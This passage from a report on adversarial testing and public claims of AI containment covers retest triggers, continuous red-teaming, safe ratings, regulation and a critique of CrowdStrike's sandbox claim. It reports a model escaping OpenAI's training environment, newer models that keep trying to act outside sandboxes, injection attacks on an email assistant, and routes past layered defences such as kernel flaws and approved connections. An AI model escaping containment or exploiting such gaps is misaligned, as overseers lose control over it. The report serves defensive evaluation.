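| The developer changes a model, filter setting, permission rule or connected service | Repeat every attack that ever worked, then search the changed part again |
| Somebody publishes a flaw in a trusted part | Try that flaw at once, and again after the fix |
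| A clearly stronger attacking model becomes available | Repeat the full search with at least the old budget |
| Monitoring records a bypass or an unexplained near miss | Find out why the test missed it, then search for variants |
| The contained AI becomes more capable through training | Tell the new version to break out and measure how often it succeeds |

The last event occurs constantly during training, since the contained model is also a potential attacker and keeps changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a containment test, which would make each run a natural point for a retest.

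### Expiry dates and continuous testing

Triggers work only if somebody notices them. A fixed expiry date doesn't have this weakness, and customers can check it without knowing anything about the system. But any date is a guess. If relevant changes happen at random, once every two months on average, the chance that none has happened after six months is 5%.

Developers could review containment test results both on a schedule and after specified changes, as OpenAI does with the safety reports on its most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether these reports need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

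A six-month expiry date alone would have been far too late for OpenAI's training environment, where the September escape happened about a month after the company announced a pause to strengthen its defences.

OpenAI now tests its containment continuously, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explained on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine around it, and a network boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to cross these boundaries or get online. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company didn't claim its environments were impossible to breach.

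Continuous testing shortens the time between a mistake and its discovery, which is an advantage over any expiry date. But testing can be continuous with only one attempt a day, so the search budget still matters. Testers should count the effort since the last relevant change rather than since the programme began. If the agents have attacked for a year but the network rules changed yesterday, they have tested the new rules for one day.

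The choice of attacker also matters, because OpenAI's models may share blind spots and a model in training could become better at escaping than the finished models that test its sandbox. Outside testers can help with the shared blind spots. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from the firm Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems.

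Some bypasses will happen before testing can find them, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and on stopping models quickly. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system called Control Room can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whereas the September run took more than two hours to stop. Monitors automatically pause the work if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

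Few developers can afford a permanent team of attacking agents. For the email assistant, a reasonable schedule might be to rerun every attack that has succeeded with each update, run a new adaptive search each month, and hire testers again after a major change or after six months, whichever comes first. If an update changes the recipient rule, the next search shouldn't wait for its monthly date.

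## Writing and judging a public claim of containment

Customers of the email assistant will never see its test logs. They have to decide whether to let it read their mail based on a sentence on a web page. Makers of safes and bank cards have had this problem for much longer, and testers in both industries rate a product by how much work it takes to defeat it.

### Ratings for safes and smartcards

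UL, an American product-testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attack and with which tools. To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must keep testers out for 15 minutes while they attack it with common hand tools and portable power tools. For TRTL-30, it must keep them out for 30 minutes, and they may also use cutting torches. Only time spent working on the safe counts. Neither rating means that a safe is burglar-proof, but both help a buyer choose. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes can reasonably buy a TL-15 safe, but a jeweller whose shop is empty all weekend can't rely on one.

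Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators score an attack on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, lists the point ranges in the general method. Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months, expertise from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in several fields, and knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for the most closely guarded secrets. The total is the attack potential. Developers use it to describe the attackers they expect (Ruiz Gualda, 2009, *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*), and evaluators use it to test whether the product resists an attacker of that strength.

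Specialists have adapted the method to particular products. The European project EURO-MILS suggested values for systems that, much like a sandbox, keep programs strictly apart on one machine. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, because repeating it may be much easier once somebody has published a script. The evaluator then adds the two scores.

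### What carries over to AI

The five factors make a good checklist for a threat model. For the email assistant, knowledge covers the filter's documentation, and equipment covers computing power and the attacking model. Opportunity is largely the number of hostile emails an attacker can send before somebody blocks them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how much an attack's success can depend on the opportunities the attacker has. British government testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with the company's account bans switched off. By the end of the collaboration, a successful attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during its development. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it. The testers also had versions of the model without some of its guardrails and could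 read the safety monitors' reasoning, so their successes are a poor guide to how often an outsider would succeed.

A safe is rated by how long it resists attack, which matters because the police need time to arrive. Within limits, the same reasoning also applies to containment. If an agent needs a day to break out of its virtual machine and monitors stop it within minutes of the first suspicious action, the boundary may be strong enough. But stopping the run took more than two hours in OpenAI's September escape, and even a fast response is too late to protect a secret as short as a single forecast figure.

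The largest difference is that an attack on the assistant can be copied, while a burglar who has opened one safe has to do the work again at the next. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find an email that gets past the assistant and $1 to send it to each company, and each forecast is worth $5,000 to the thief. Against one company, the thief loses $45,001. Against 1,000 companies with the same assistant, the attack costs $51,000 and could bring in $5 million. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and considers remote attacks of much greater interest than physical ones.

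Adding the effort of finding an attack to the effort of repeating it makes a widely sold AI product look safer than it is, because only the first attacker has to find the attack. A claim about effort should give both figures, and a customer should focus mainly on the effort of repeating the attack if other companies use the same product.

Points-based ratings also handle combinations of attacks poorly, which GlobalPlatform lists as a gap. In July 2025, CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, and the whole chain worked about half the time, which separate scores for each part would not have shown.

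A rating can also fall sharply without any change to the product. An escape that takes several experts more than six months scores 27 points for time and expertise, but the same escape scores 1 if an AI agent finds it in a day for a user with no expertise. Trail of Bits' test of a virtual machine came close to the second case, although the tester was a professional. Models also differ in persistence. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. An effort rating for an AI boundary therefore needs a date and the names of the attacking models.

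### What current rules and guidance ask for

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers developers a voluntary five-step plan, from stating what the safeguards must achieve to judging whether the evidence is good enough. The principles concern people who try to misuse a model, so they apply better to filters and refusals than to a sandbox around an agent.

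A companion work, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, comes closer to the way safes are rated. It describes a hypothetical developer who measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how far that effort would discourage real misuse. This is more useful than a bare success rate because it helps the developer decide whether to release the model. The estimate still depends on assumptions about how determined attackers are, which the developer can't learn from the test.

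In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers defining the aim of an evaluation, running it and reporting the results, but only for automated benchmarks. CAISI, which wrote it, planned separate guidelines for other kinds of test. In February, CAISI published a recommendation for statistical models that often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, with examples from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Those methods could help with related trials, though the examples measured knowledge and reasoning and involved no attacks. In July, NIST also published draft templates for public documentation, Amironesei and Dunietz's (2026) *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. That month, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of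 government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on evaluation that excludes adversarial testing of safeguards.

Of these rules, only the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. The details go to the regulator, and neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to tell the public what the attackers spent. In practice, the rules also cover training sandboxes only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU's rules and a similar Californian law, applies to models that customers can use, but to internal models only in some cases where they might get around oversight.

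OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 go further on containment than any of these, because they call for a safety case before each major training run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and they question how AI developers have used the idea. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and treats them as a goal.

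*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The document must cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring, and attackers must keep testing the sandbox and the systems around it. A colleague then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a new flaw that might undermine the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

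The dissent report is the most promising part, because it gives a colleague the job of disbelieving a clean result. But that colleague still works for OpenAI, and the public doesn't see the exchange. The guidelines let internal oversight bodies and auditors see safety cases, but commit to publishing only the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

Another difficulty, which Long (2026) raises in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, is that safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe when people use it as intended, in the conditions its designers planned for. A containment claim is about an attacker who misuses the system in conditions the designers didn't plan for, so a developer who borrows the safety case format from aviation has to add the attacker to it.

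| Guidance | Binding? | Must developers publish the attacker's budget and methods? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's principles | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | No | No; its subject is automated benchmarks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act behind it is binding | No; details go to the regulator |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Only on OpenAI, by its own choice | No; safety cases stay with the company and its auditors |

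A developer could follow all four and still tell the public only that nothing has ever escaped.

### The claim that a system couldn't be fooled

General advertising law also applies to containment claims. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, took action against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, for allegedly making false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims, including that its software had no racial or gender bias (FTC, 2024). According to *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?* (Ensor, 2024), IntelliVision also told potential customers that photos and video images couldn't fool its anti-spoofing technology, which checks for a live person in front of the camera.

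IntelliVision claimed that a photo could not fool its system. Like a claim of containment, this means that an attacker cannot get past a barrier. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support for the claim, and did not have to produce a photo that fooled the system. The burden of proof belongs on the company because a customer rarely has the means to search for a bypass, and the company already knows what tests it ran.

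The company settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the proposed order barred misleading statements about how well the technology works, including its ability to recognise a live person, and required "competent and reliable testing" to support claims about bias. The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

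The FTC brought a related case in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado's claim was about accuracy rather than resistance to attack, so IntelliVision is the closer precedent for containment. Neither case settles how strong an attacker a company must test against. If a vendor ran AgentDojo's fixed template and then advertised that "no injection gets through", it could cite that test in its defense, and a regulator would need a standard for calling the test inadequate.

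### A minimum report

This report proposes the list below; no existing rule prescribes it. Each item closes a gap that has let someone misread a clean result. The right-hand column gives an example for the email assistant, using invented figures.

| Item | What to state | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a bypass, and who or what decides | The forecast figure leaves the company in digits or words; a program and a person check the mail server's records |
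| System version | Model, settings, safeguards and connected services | Version 2.3, with the mail filter and recipient rule on |
| Threat model | What attackers know, can reach and see after each attempt | Testers had read the filter's documentation and saw every reply |
| Methods | Kinds of attack, and the names of any attacking models | 40 hired testers wrote their own emails; no automated search |
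| Budget | The limit per target and the total, in at least two units | 50 emails per mailbox; 600 hours in all |
| Trials and their dependence | How many, what they share, and the results of every earlier round | 400 mailboxes, ten per tester; an earlier round found three bypasses, which the developer fixed |
| Upper bound | The 95% bound and the assumption behind it | 0.75% if trials are independent, 1.4% if a tester's trials have a correlation of 0.1 |
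| Planted-bypass result | How many, how many the testers found, and what they missed | Six of ten; all four misses involved attachments |
| Usefulness | Ordinary tasks completed in the same configuration | 84% without a hostile email in the mailbox, 79% with one |
| Assumptions | Trusted parts, and how somebody checked each | The server records every outgoing message; the list of company addresses is correct |
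| Date | When the tests ran, and what ends the result's validity | 2 to 13 November 2026; expires after six months or any change to the system version |

The higher bound comes from the formula for related trials. With ten trials per tester and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 trials are equivalent to 400/1.9, or about 210, independent trials. The correlation would be estimated by running the same attacks with the filter switched off. Both bounds support the prediction of less than 2%. If each tester's ten trials were equivalent to only one independent trial, the bound would be 7.2% and would not support the prediction.

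A report should include earlier rounds of testing, because a developer could otherwise repeat the test until a round had no successful attacks. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, a round of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of being clean, and a developer who runs five rounds has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean round to publish. It's legitimate to fix a flaw and test again, but the developer should tell readers about it.

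The report should mark any item with no data "not measured". If the planted-bypass row has no data, the claim may still be true, but a customer has reason not to put much weight on the zero. The advertisement can be short if it links to the full report. For example, it could say, "In November 2026, 40 testers with 50 emails per mailbox failed to get a forecast out of any of 400 mailboxes."

### Matching the words to the evidence

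The following scale of wording is also a proposal.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Our testers found no bypass" | The log, methods and budget, and a check that the attacks ran and the grader could recognise a success |
| "The cheapest bypass we found took 100 expert hours" | Several independent attackers, at least one of whom succeeded, and the hours of those who failed |
| "Attackers of type A with budget B succeed against fewer than p% of targets" | Adaptive attacks, enough effectively independent trials, and a good planted-bypass result |
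| "A bypass is impossible if assumptions S hold" | A proof or a similarly tight argument, S in full, and tests of S on the system in use |
| "A bypass is impossible" | No evidence is enough |

The second wording is the closest equivalent to a safe's rating, but a developer can use it only if its boundary has failed. That makes it hard to market, though "100 hours" is more useful to a customer than "never". Anthropic's reports on its classifiers already include such figures.

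A conditional guarantee that depends on a doubtful assumption can be worth less than a well-tested rate, so moving down the table doesn't always give a customer more protection. A developer can use different wordings for different parts of a system. For the email assistant, the recipient rule might support the claim "impossible to send mail outside the company if the address list is correct and the server obeys the rule", while the filter would support only a rate. Since the testers missed every planted weakness that involved attachments, the developer should limit the claimed rate to emails without attachments.

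Words such as "secure", "robust" and "hardened" do not belong on the scale, because no result would contradict them. A developer can still use them as a heading if a sentence from the table follows.

### CrowdStrike's agents

The security company CrowdStrike uses AI agents to find software flaws and imitate attackers, and it has to keep those agents contained. In August 2026, CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* stated, "To date, none of our offensive agents have escaped their intended sandbox boundaries." The page describes the defences in detail, so it is a fairer test of the minimum report than a claim without that detail would be.

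| Item | What the page discloses |
|---|---|
| Event | Seven kinds of unauthorised behaviour, from sending data out to running up costs |
| System version | Seven layers of defence, but no versions; some layers may be off in a given experiment |
| Threat model | A capable, persistent agent that may use any channel or follow planted instructions |
| Methods | "Diverse models, tools, and adversarial evaluation harnesses", without names |
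| Budget | Not disclosed |
| Trials and their dependence | Not disclosed |
| Upper bound | Not disclosed, and readers can't calculate one |
| Planted-bypass result | Not disclosed |
| Usefulness | Kinds of task, but no completion rates |
| Assumptions | Seven known limitations, described frankly |
| Date | "To date", with no start and no expiry |

The definition of an escape is unusually broad, but the sentence about escapes is narrower. An agent that collected a password for later use, or ran up a huge bill, would meet the definition without leaving its "sandbox boundaries" in the ordinary sense. Readers can't tell whether the reported zero covers such cases. Some break-ins are also part of an agent's task, so somebody has to judge which actions were out of bounds, and the page doesn't identify a grader.

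The system version has a similar problem. In its checklist, CrowdStrike promises the same baseline policy and set of controls for every agent, but in the main text it allows for inactive layers. Both could be true if the baseline is small. But a test in which an agent fails to escape from seven layers provides no evidence about configurations with fewer.

CrowdStrike mainly argues that an agent would have to defeat several independent layers. The design has strengths. Each agent runs in its own disposable virtual machine, the network blocks everything not on an approved list, and a proxy adds passwords to requests so that the agent never holds them. The layers are less independent than CrowdStrike suggests, though. On Linux, the container and the process sandbox both rely on the kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. CrowdStrike acknowledges that its process sandbox can't withstand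 such a flaw and relies on the containers and the virtual machine as backup, but only the virtual machine is a separate barrier against kernel flaws. Trail of Bits' agent used kernel flaws, among others.

The page also calls sending data out "impossible at the network layer", but the agents may contact approved destinations, such as the company that supplies the model, and any permitted connection can become a way out, as in the Hugging Face incident. The claim would be accurate if it said "blocked except to the listed destinations" and included the list among its assumptions.

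None of this is evidence that an agent escaped. CrowdStrike may have run thousands of severe tests, and its logs, which the agents can't alter, would be a good basis for a stronger claim. From what it has published, the sentence could read:

As of August 2026, CrowdStrike had not detected any AI agent leaving its sandbox without permission during its own security research. The specific aim of some tests was to find ways out. The models, tools and active defences varied. CrowdStrike has not published the number of tests, the agents' budgets or a check that its staff would have noticed an escape.

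The claim says "detected" instead of "none have escaped" because a log can support only a claim about detected escapes. With the right figures, CrowdStrike could make a stronger claim about the rate of escapes. Suppose it had told one named model to escape from one fixed configuration in 300 independent runs of 20 million tokens each, and had detected no escapes. Suppose also that its monitors had caught 19 of 20 planted escapes. It could then write that it expects fewer than about 1% of such runs to end in an escape that its monitors would catch. A customer with another model or fewer containment layers would know that the figure doesn't apply to them.

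### Secrecy, cost and the word "guarantee"

Most items in a minimum report would give attackers little help, though a developer might cite that risk as a reason not to publish. OpenAI's account of its 2025 work with the American and British institutes describes the testers' access, more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, the kinds of weakness they found and a success rate of about 50%. It doesn't explain how to repeat an attack, and OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses in CAISI's attack chain within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

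Some details are more sensitive. If the email assistant's report reveals that testers missed every planted weakness in attachments, attackers know where to start. The number of suspicious messages that triggers a block is just as useful to them. A developer can leave out such details until it has fixed the problem, and show them to an auditor or a large customer in confidence. The number of trials and the budget rarely need this protection. Publishing these figures hurts the developer mainly when they are embarrassingly low, which is also when customers most need to see them.

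Cost is a stronger objection. A two-person company can't hire 40 testers or give agents hundreds of billions of tokens. It can still make a smaller claim that costs little to support, such as "none found in 20 trials". Automated attackers have also become cheap. Many runs in the container escape benchmark cost about a dollar. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* similarly uses preliminary, low-cost evaluations of severe risks for developers whose models aren't yet among the most capable. A small company that uses a larger one's sandbox unchanged could cite the larger company's report and test only what it added.

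A small developer that reports honestly can still lose customers, because "none found in 20 trials" looks weak next to a competitor's "unbreakable". Better reporting alone won't fix that. Enforcement against unsupported claims would help by making it riskier for the competitor to use that word.

Dropping the word "guarantee" altogether would hide a real difference, although there is a case for it. Readers remember the word and forget the condition, and it encourages companies to promise more than they can show. On its page, for example, CrowdStrike says its design goal is to guarantee that sensitive material can't leave, a few lines after conceding that no single layer is perfect. But a correctly implemented differential privacy guarantee covers even attackers nobody has thought of, which a clean test never does. If a developer had to describe both as "strong protection", customers would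 lose that information.

It makes sense to reserve the word "guarantee" for claims backed by a proof or a similarly tight argument, and to state the main assumption in the same sentence. "We guarantee that your data cannot leave" doesn't meet this standard because it states no assumption. An acceptable claim would be "If the mail server obeys the recipient rule and the address list is correct, no email can make the assistant send mail outside the company", which doesn't need the word "guarantee".
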